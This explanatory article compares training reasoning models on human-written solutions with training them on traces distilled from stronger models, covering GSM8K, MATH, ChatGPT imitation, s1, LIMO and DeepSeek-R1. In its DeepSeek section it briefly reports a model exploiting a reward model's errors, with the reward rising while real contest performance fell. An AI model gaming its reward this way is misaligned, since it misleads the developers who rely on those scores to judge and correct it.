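# Training reasoning models on a stronger model's output or on human-written solutions: cost, quality and the limits of imitation

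## How a model learns reasoning from written examples

Developers can teach a language model to solve mathematics and programming problems by training it further on worked solutions. People such as textbook authors, contest organisers and paid contractors write some of these solutions, and other language models, usually larger or more capable ones, write the rest. Since about 2021 researchers have compared the two sources, mostly in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. The comparison matters for cost, because expert time and model output differ greatly in price, and for the quality of the resulting model. It also bears on the general question of whether a learner can surpass what it imitates.

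### From next-token prediction to fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, the words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks into which software splits text. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of general text. The resulting base model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Xiao and Zhu (2026) note in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* that a base model given an article and a request to summarise it will probably write more of the article.

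Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, each of them a prompt with the response that the developers want. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the tokens of the response count. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the response's tokens, the loss on that example is

L = −ln p(y₁ | x) − ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the example. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the contribution grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the total.

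Suppose the prompt asks for the product of 7 and 8, and the training set might contain either of two three-token responses.

| Target response | Probability of each token | −ln of each | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer", ":", "56" | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.69, 0.22, 0.11 | 1.02 |
| "Clearly", ",", "56" | 0.02, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.91, 0.22, 0.11 | 4.24 |

Both responses are correct, but the lower one has four times the loss, entirely because the model gave its opening word a probability of one in fifty. The network computes a raw score for every token before it outputs probabilities, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. That is −0.98 for "Clearly", −0.5 for "Answer" and −0.1 for "56", so the largest correction goes to a choice of phrase and the smallest to the arithmetic. Unfamiliar text can be useful,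 since a model has little to learn from tokens it already predicts. But the loss does not distinguish text that is unfamiliar because it contains a new method from text that is unfamiliar because its style is unusual.

The effect appears in real training runs. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on solutions to competition problems. The loss started at 0.86 on human-written solutions and at 0.57 on solutions with the right answer from a larger Gemma model. If these figures are averages per token, as is usual, the small model gave the typical token a probability of about 0.42 in the human text and 0.57 in the larger model's. The researchers also had the larger model deliberately write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and on those the loss started at 0.59. Loss measures how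 well the model predicts the text, so a low loss doesn't show that the mathematics is right.

### Teachers, students and the alternative to copying

Researchers call the model that generates training examples the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. In its older, narrower sense, distillation meant training the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible token, but in work on reasoning it usually means fine-tuning on text the teacher generated. A human-written demonstration is a worked solution by a person. A reasoning trace, or trace, is the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer. Many models enclose the trace between special markers so that an application can hide it from the user.

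Developers who collect traces from a teacher often use rejection sampling, which means generating several traces for each problem and keeping only those that pass a check. The verifier that performs the check may be a program that compares the final answer with a known result or runs the code against tests, or it may be another model that judges the text.

Reinforcement learning does not need example solutions. The student model writes its own attempts at a problem, a verifier or another scoring model rates them, and an algorithm changes the student's parameters to make attempts with better scores more likely. These attempts are on-policy data, meaning that the student produced them during training, while a fixed set of solutions from a textbook or a teacher is off-policy data. Xiao and Zhu explain that a student that has seen only finished solutions will eventually, on a new problem, write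 a step that none of them contained. It has no example of how to continue from there, and its errors can accumulate. One remedy, on-policy distillation, combines the two approaches. The student writes the solution and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token, which requires running the large teacher model throughout training.

### One problem written out twice

A competition problem from the MATH dataset illustrates how human-written demonstrations differ from model traces. Let a and b be positive real numbers with a > b and ab = 8. What is the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/(a − b)? A textbook solution, close to the official one, runs as follows.

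> Since a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab = (a − b)² + 16, the expression equals (a − b) + 16/(a − b). The arithmetic mean of two positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, so this sum is at least 2√16 = 8. Equality holds when a − b = 4, which together with ab = 8 gives a = 2√3 + 2 and b = 2√3 − 2. The minimum is 8.

An exploratory trace for the same problem might look like this.

> I'll start with some numbers. a = 4, b = 2 gives 20/2 = 10, and a = 8, b = 1 gives 65/7, about 9.29, so the minimum is at most 9.29. Maybe I can use a² + b² ≥ 2ab = 16. Then the expression is at least 16/(a − b), but a − b can be arbitrarily large, so this bound approaches zero. Equality also needs a = b, which the problem rules out, so this doesn't work. I need to write the numerator in terms of a − b, which gives a² + b² = (a − b)² + 16. With d = a − b, the expression is d + 16/d. This matches the earlier numbers,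 since d = 2 gives 2 + 8 = 10 and d = 7 gives 7 + 16/7, about 9.29. d + 16/d is at least 8, with equality at d = 4. To check that d = 4 is possible, I solve b(b + 4) = 8 and get b = −2 + √12, about 1.46, which is positive, and a is about 5.46. Then a² + b² = 32, and 32/4 = 8. The answer is 8.

In the textbook version, every token the student learns to predict belongs to a valid derivation, but the derivation leaves out the reason for rewriting the numerator in terms of a − b, which is the one idea the problem requires. A reader with some training can work out that reason, but a model learning to predict the next token is given the rewriting as the first line, with no sign of how to find such a line in another problem.

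*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) generalizes this observation. It argues that a written solution to a simple exercise, such as a high-school algebra problem, follows much the same process that produced it. But the published solution to a hard problem is the end product of a long search that its writer left out, so a model trained on the solution has no examples of that search to learn from.

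The exploratory version restores part of that search by including test values, an inequality that leads nowhere, the reason for dropping it, and two checks. Its drawback is that the loss counts the tokens of the failed attempt like all the others. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) studied this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained on search records full of backtracking learned to make the mistake first and repair it afterwards, and they followed the search order of the training data. Models trained only on correct solutions were free to find shorter routes and skipped many of the inefficient steps. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) presents a method meant to separate the repair from the error. The model first trains on clean solutions, then explores while a validator records which branches fail, and finally trains on examples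 built from that record. For a failed branch, the target text is an instruction to return to an earlier step, with the reason for the failure.

A student model gets only the written steps in a trace, and these also don't reveal everything about the model that wrote them. Xiao and Zhu point to evidence that a model's internal computation can reach an answer before the written steps do, and that a faulty trace can still end in the right answer.

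### Where the solutions came from

Two datasets from 2021 supplied most of the human-written demonstrations and recur in nearly every later experiment. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems with solutions in ordinary sentences. Of these, 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Freelancers from Upwork wrote the first thousand problems, and the data-labelling company Surge AI organised the rest. The contractors had instructions to explain as much as possible in their own style. GPT-3 generated seed questions that they could use, change or ignore. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded those on which the answers differed. A second check on a subset still found disagreement on 1.7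 percent of the problems checked.

A version of GPT-3 with six billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the test problems after fine-tuning on full solutions, but only 5.2 percent after fine-tuning to give the answer directly. The two models differed in more than their training, because the one trained on full solutions also wrote out its steps during the test and so used more computation on each problem.

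The other dataset is MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). Its 12,500 problems come from American high-school competitions such as the AMC and the AIME, and 7,500 of them are for training. Each has a full solution and a final answer in a fixed format that a program can read. The team also added more than 100,000 Khan Academy exercises with solutions, and about five million exercises generated by scripts. The competition problems are hard for people too. On a sample of twenty, a student who disliked mathematics solved eight, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved eighteen.

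The models of the time did very badly, scoring between 3.0 and 6.9 percent. This experiment does separate training on steps from writing them at test time. A GPT-2 model trained on full solutions but answering directly scored 6.9 percent, against 6.3 percent for one trained on answers alone. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from such results that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent. Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, passed 40 percent fifteen months later. Both datasets are now nearly saturated as tests, and Xiao and Zhu warn that models may have seen the questions during pre-training. Experiments on these datasets are still informative about training methods, but less so about what the best current systems can do.

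Human-written solutions were expensive, and in 2022 researchers began using models to write solutions instead. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, used a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model as the teacher. They asked it to think step by step, kept the solutions with the right final answer, and fine-tuned student models of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on them with the next-token objective. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the largest student solved 33 percent, compared with 5 percent when the same model was only prompted to reason step by step. The teacher could also write many different solutions to the same problem, which contractors rarely do. With sixty-four solutions per problem, the student reached 53 percent.

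A year later, *TinyGSM* (2023) used no human-written training examples. GPT-3.5 wrote both the problems, modeled on GSM8K, and the solutions, which were short Python programs. Fine-tuning on them raised the accuracy of Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, from 44.6 to 68.2 percent on the GSM8K test.

### Counting correct answers

Scores like these depend on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@1 is the average share of problems solved in one attempt. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts is correct, and maj@k is the share for which the most common answer among k attempts is correct. Drawing only k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced a steadier method, which is to generate a larger number n of attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k)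 is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all wrong.

Take three problems with ten attempts at each.

| Problem | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Maj@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7, no answer more than twice | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 7, five with the same answer | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0 |
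| C | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The model has the same chance of success on A and B, but on B it keeps making the same mistake, so the vote picks that wrong answer. Voting helps when the wrong answers differ from one another. The method goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the largest Minerva model scored 33.6 percent on MATH with a single answer and 50.3 percent with a vote over 64. A user can take a vote without knowing the solution, whereas pass@k requires someone to recognise the correct attempt, so it is better understood as a measure of what the model is able to solve.

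Fine-tuning can raise a model's single-attempt score while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K for 100 passes through the same solutions. Its single-attempt score rose almost throughout, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply, because the model had become overconfident and its attempts covered fewer approaches.

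### Three meanings of "imitation limit"

An imitation limit is a bound on what a student model can learn, caused by copying a particular source. The term covers at least three separate claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Ho and colleagues tested both on a puzzle about whether a coin still shows heads after a series of flips. The teacher scored 92.7 percent, and a student with 1.3 billion parameters scored 100. The comparison somewhat favours the student, which had trained for exactly this task on solutions that excluded the teacher's wrong answers, while the teacher had only a bare instruction. Better teachers still produced better students.

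Another claim is that the student cannot absorb what its source offers, however good the source is. On GSM8K the same teacher solved 40.3 percent of the problems, while its students solved 3.1, 4.7 and 6.8 percent, in order of size. All three learned from the same solutions, so the differences among them must come from the students. Size is the obvious explanation here. Another possible explanation is that the text was far from what the students would write themselves, and so began with a high loss. If the problem is absorption rather than a ceiling set by the teacher, a stronger teacher may not help, and the developer has to change the student or the text.

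The last claim is that the student learns to imitate the form of the solutions without learning to solve the problems. GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on MATH solutions, wrote correct mathematical notation and steps that seemed to fit the question, but many of the steps were illogical. When Hendrycks and colleagues had it write a full solution before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9 to 5.3 percent, probably because early mistakes led to errors in the text that followed. In its solution to the problem above about a and b, the model set s = a + b, cited the inequality between the quadratic and the arithmetic mean, applied it to an expression that it does not fit, and two lines later equated s²/2 + 2s² with 8. The final answer was still correct, so a program that compares only final answers would accept this solution.

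## Open models trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023

In early 2023 many developers tried to catch up with ChatGPT by fine-tuning smaller open models on answers from OpenAI's models. The models they released included Alpaca and Vicuna. Vicuna's developers put its quality at 90 percent of ChatGPT's, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models.

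The student models were OpenAI's older GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two models from Meta's open LLaMA family, with 7 billion and 13 billion. The team built its main training set from material that users had already posted online: about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus, and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. In a sample of the ShareGPT queries, about a third were requests for a piece of writing and a sixth concerned code. The team fine-tuned the models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens to test the effect of more data.

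About seventy crowd workers then compared answers to 255 prompts. For each prompt, they saw an unlabeled pair of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, and chose the better one or called a tie. They rated about 70 percent of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

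The benchmark results were much worse. The team tested the models on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Natural Questions (factual questions with answers in Wikipedia). The models trained on conversations did not improve on the models they started from on any of these benchmarks, and they declined on some. The Natural Questions results, where ChatGPT scored 31, also cover models trained on a second kind of dataset.

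| Student | No imitation data | Broad conversations | Questions like the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

### Why the raters were satisfied

The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13 percent of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 99 percent after only 20 million tokens. When the best imitation model was asked how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another, it wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong throughout.

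A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can judge the layout and tone of such an answer but not its accuracy. The team also removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers could not assess them reliably, so the ratings don't measure performance on code.

The training objective helps explain why the student models picked up ChatGPT's style so easily. Lists and confident openings recur in thousands of examples, each pushing the student in the same direction, while a particular fact may appear once or never. Coding and problem solving also depend on skills that a model can hardly learn from a few conversations on each topic. Part of the decline on Natural Questions may be less serious, because the benchmark requires an exact match with a reference answer and a model trained on conversations tends to give longer answers. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines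 to a mismatch between conversational data and the benchmarks.

Imitation worked much better when the training data targeted one task. Given ten sample questions, ChatGPT generated 6,000 more question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these pairs closed 5 points of the 14-point gap between the smaller LLaMA and ChatGPT, and 7 points of the 11-point gap for the larger one. The pairs gave the models practice with the kind of question and short answer that the test required. Six thousand pairs can't have contained most of the facts in the test, so much of the gain probably came from LLaMA making better use of facts it had already learned.

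### The case for better base models

Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model but improved little with additional conversations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should improve their base models instead of collecting more imitation data. They argued that a model acquires its knowledge in pre-training, that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to extract what it knows, and that a set of answers a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data could not supply the missing knowledge. They added that training a student on facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

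Their own table contains an exception, in which the 7-billion-parameter model with task-specific training scored 22 and the 13-billion-parameter model without it scored 20. On that task, suitable data helped more than almost doubling the model's size. The team used size as a proxy for base model quality and tried only simple ways of collecting data. They left open whether a different kind of teacher output would work better.

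### A thousand long traces

Two experiments from early 2025 trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on a different kind of output: long reasoning traces on difficult problems. Most of the problems had answers that a program or another model could check. Qwen's pre-training had also included far more mathematics than that of the LLaMA models of 2023.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions and used a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, to write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled a thousand of the rest across subjects, favoring long traces. These examples contain 4.7 million tokens, about 3 percent of the largest amount in the 2023 experiment. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

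*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 training examples. The solutions in the first version came from a pool of official solutions, solutions by human experts and "AI specialists", and output from Qwen models, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's traces. The team kept solutions with correct answers and selected among them by quality. LIMO's original result therefore does not cleanly separate the effect of human-written solutions from that of model-written ones.

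The team replaced this dataset in July 2025, according to the project's repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). Reasoning models wrote all 800 solutions in the new version, and people designed only the selection method. A formula scored each solution by its length and by how often it used words such as "verify", "perhaps" and "therefore".

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
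| Qwen student, as measured for s1 | 26.7 | 84.0 | – |
| s1, Gemini traces | 50.0 | 92.6 | 26.7 |
| s1.1, DeepSeek-R1 traces | 56.7 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen student, as measured for LIMO | 16.5 | 79.4 | – |
| LIMO, 817 examples | 57.1 | 94.8 | 44.6 |
| LIMO, revised, 800 examples | 63.3 | 95.6 | – |

AIME scores are percentages of thirty problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH. The two teams' scores for the untrained student differ by ten points on AIME 2024, probably because one team took a single answer per problem and the other averaged over several, so the gains are not directly comparable. The s1 scores in the table exclude budget forcing, in which the software suppresses the stop marker when the model is about to stop reasoning and appends the word "Wait". Budget forcing raised s1's score on AIME 2024 to 56.7, compared with 60.0 for its teacher.

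These results contradict the broad version of the 2023 conclusion, that imitation improves a model's style but not its problem solving. They fit the narrower finding that imitation works when it concentrates on one kind of task. They also support the emphasis on the base model. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size, on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0 percent on AIME 2024.

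A stronger base model was not enough by itself. When the same team fine-tuned the stronger Qwen2.5 on 100,000 ordinary step-by-step solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, its AIME score fell from 16.5 to 6.5. With the same student model, the choice of examples changed the score by fifty points.

Much of what the students learned may again be style, but the style of a reasoning trace can affect accuracy. Unlike a list format, a habit of checking results gives a model the chance to correct them. This would explain how s1 could learn from its traces even though a grading model judged only 53.6 percent of them correct.

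### Drawing out ability or adding it

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their student gained the ability to reason in pre-training and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues hold much the same view. The other possibility is that the student learns new procedures from the traces, or learns to carry out procedures reliably enough to solve a whole problem.

The small number of examples is the main argument for activation, and an experiment with only 20 traces, described in a later section, strengthens it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the argument into a measurement. Let C(T, δ) be the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, and C(T, δ | θ) the length of the shortest program that does so with access to a model's parameters θ. The information that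 the model contains about the task is then

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any working program gives an upper limit. The team wrote programs that contained compressed training examples, small parameter updates or prompts. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, translation and following instructions, and on some of them a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

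For a similar estimate for s1, suppose the student predicted its training traces about as well as the small Gemma model in the previous section predicted the larger one's solutions, with a loss of 0.57 nats (0.82 bits) per token. The 4.7 million tokens would then compress to about half a megabyte, while the student's parameters occupy about 64 gigabytes.

But program length doesn't reflect running time. Given unlimited time, a few kilobytes of code can play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but that doesn't mean the computer could already play chess in any useful sense. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that programs working with an only pre-trained model often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach the model's best performance. After post-training, which consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, much shorter programs were enough. A user who can't practically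 reach an ability before post-training may reasonably call it new.

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divided the AIME 2024 problems into four levels of difficulty. The Qwen student solved about 10 percent of the medium problems before fine-tuning and about 90 percent after training on roughly a thousand traces. The team had sorted the problems partly by how s1.1 and LIMO performed on them, so some of this jump follows from the definition of "medium". The mathematical topic of the traces hardly mattered. About 500 long traces in the style of DeepSeek-R1 were enough, whether they covered algebra, geometry or calculus. If traces on one topic help with problems on another, they probably don't supply missing mathematical knowledge.

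By contrast, models trained on about a thousand traces solved only roughly 25 percent of hard problems, and accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of traces until it levelled off near 65 percent. This conflicts with the s1 team's finding that training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial advantage over training on the selected thousand. But the confidence interval for that comparison on AIME 2024 ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full set, which is too wide to exclude a useful gain.

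Sun and colleagues trace many failures on hard problems to unreliable individual steps. If a solution has ten independent steps and a model gets each right 80 percent of the time, it solves the problem in 11 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step, it succeeds in 82 percent. The score can therefore rise sharply even if the model could already do every step some of the time, though the improved reliability is a real change.

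Giving the original model many attempts at each problem helps show whether fine-tuning added ability. If the original model sometimes solves the problems that the fine-tuned model solves regularly, fine-tuning mostly made existing successes more frequent. For s1, a vote over 64 answers from the original model did not match the fine-tuned model, but pass@k is the better measure here because it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. A later section covers pass@k evidence that distillation does add ability.

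Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a base model writes the text and signals from a reasoning model determine when to switch on particular behaviours. If the hybrid performs like the reasoning model, the base model could presumably already produce the behaviours, but not at the right times. This is imperfect evidence, because the researchers derived the switches from places where the two models disagreed about the reasoning model's own text, so the switches may add some of the reasoning model's skill.

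The most direct test would use a student model whose pre-training data was controlled. *LittleLearner* (2026) provides such a model, with 5 billion parameters and pre-training mathematics limited to the level of American elementary school. Adding hand-written worked examples to the prompt brought modest gains on problems within that level and none on problems beyond it. But prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so this result doesn't show what fine-tuning can do. If the same model could solve the more advanced problems after fine-tuning on a thousand traces, the traces would have to be the source of the new ability.

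## DeepSeek-R1 and the models trained on its reasoning

The traces behind s1.1 came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 along with six smaller models trained on its data. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built them, and a later, expanded version also documents the training data and how people helped prepare it. The developers wanted to rely as little as possible on human-written solutions. They argued that such solutions often leave out reflection and checking, and that a model trained to copy them has no chance to find better methods than people use.

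### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. It first trained this model by reinforcement learning alone and called the result R1-Zero. In the prompt, DeepSeek asked the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but gave no guidance on how to reason.

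For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A program compared the final answer with the known result, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. A second reward covered the use of the markers. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then gave attempt i with reward rᵢ an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

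Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 use the markers properly. The correct attempts get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, with limits on how much the model can change in one update. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

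During 10,400 training steps of 32 problems each, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was rare early in training and became common only after step 8,000.

R1-Zero had no demonstrations to copy during reinforcement learning, but its base model had seen many in pre-training. The pre-training text contained much mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model and so can't have learned from that model's output. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Leaked reasoning traces are therefore an unlikely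 explanation for the gain, but it may still depend on human-written solutions, which any large collection of mathematical text contains.

R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it followed instructions poorly.

### The cold-start examples

To fix these faults, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand long traces, which it calls "cold start" data, before starting reinforcement learning again. Most of their content came from R1-Zero, which wrote several traces for each problem. A program kept only traces with a correct final answer and a readable format, without repetition or mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, then translated the reasoning into the language of the question where necessary and added a clear solution, because R1-Zero had given only the final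 answer.

Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style, changing the wording but keeping the mathematics. A language model then rewrote more traces using these as examples, and annotators checked its output. DeepSeek did this to improve the product, because it believed that users prefer reasoning that reads like a person's thoughts. As a result, the finished R1 often writes "I", where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that it reflects DeepSeek's design choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

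The table shows the model's results at each stage of training. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming-contest problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. In ArenaHard, another model judges the quality of answers to open-ended requests.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| V3-Base after cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
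| After further reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| V3-Base after fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1, after final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

The cold-start model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of the dataset. Both models started from V3-Base, so the lower score doesn't mean that fine-tuning damaged R1-Zero. Fine-tuning on a few thousand edited traces raised the AIME score by more than forty points from the 15.6 percent at which R1-Zero's training began.

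The next round of reinforcement learning recovered most of the difference. It added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept language mixing under control during training, while mixing grew worse without it. The reward left the mathematics score about the same and slightly lowered the coding score, a loss DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability.

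### Eight hundred thousand examples

DeepSeek then used the model from this stage to produce a much larger training set. For each reasoning problem, it sampled several responses and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the model's output was sometimes chaotic and hard to read. Because these last filters concern presentation, they could remove traces with sound reasoning. A later section covers experiments on whether such filters improve the student.

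Earlier stages had used only reasoning problems that a fixed rule could check. For this set, the team added problems whose answers vary too much in form for a rule to check, and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the responses. Given the question, a reference answer and the response, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an analysis and labelled the response correct or incorrect. The team instructed it to consider the reasoning as well as the conclusion. The judge still needed a reference answer, so the method doesn't extend to problems without a known solution.

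For writing, translation and factual questions, DeepSeek instead reused part of the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-V3, and for some of these tasks had V3 write out its reasoning before the answer. Human annotators checked the results. Simple messages such as "hello" got a reply with no reasoning.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
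| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |

Guo and colleagues report about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. The table has somewhat fewer general examples, probably because it counts software-engineering tasks as code. The token shares, calculated from the other columns, show how heavily the set leans towards reasoning. If every token carries equal weight in the loss, mathematics and code account for more than nine tenths of the loss.

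DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base again on this set, so R1 is itself partly distilled from an earlier version. A final round of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning problems with general requests. Reward models trained on ranked or labelled responses scored the responses to the general requests. The team used the reward for user preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with it led the model to exploit the reward model's errors. In one such run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

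Because of this limit on reinforcement learning, DeepSeek still used human work for tasks without a reliable reward, such as creative writing. For these it relied on supervised examples that people had helped to make, and kept reinforcement learning short. Guo and colleagues call both methods indispensable. They also conclude that the key to reasoning ability is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, and that large-scale human annotation isn't needed. The results support this for mathematics and code, but they don't show that human-written solutions would have held R1-Zero back, as the developers suspected. Testing that would take a second run, identical except for starting with such solutions.

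### The six distilled models

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 800,000 examples, with two to three passes over the data for each model and no reinforcement learning. GPQA Diamond is a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. The Codeforces column gives the estimated rating a model would earn in that site's programming contests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
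|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Model that wrote the reasoning traces | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 1687 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
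| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but was far behind it on science questions and LiveCodeBench. Its base model was a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which probably contributed to this uneven result.

The reasoning traces used to train these students came from an intermediate model, before R1's final two stages of training, although the students are usually described as distilled from R1. The 32-billion-parameter student looks stronger when compared with that intermediate model instead of R1. It was within two points on AIME and MATH500 and level on Codeforces, but trailed by more than eight points on GPQA Diamond. The student seems to have learned competition mathematics from the traces more completely than scientific knowledge, which fits the earlier argument that a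 student needs to have learned most of its facts in pre-training.

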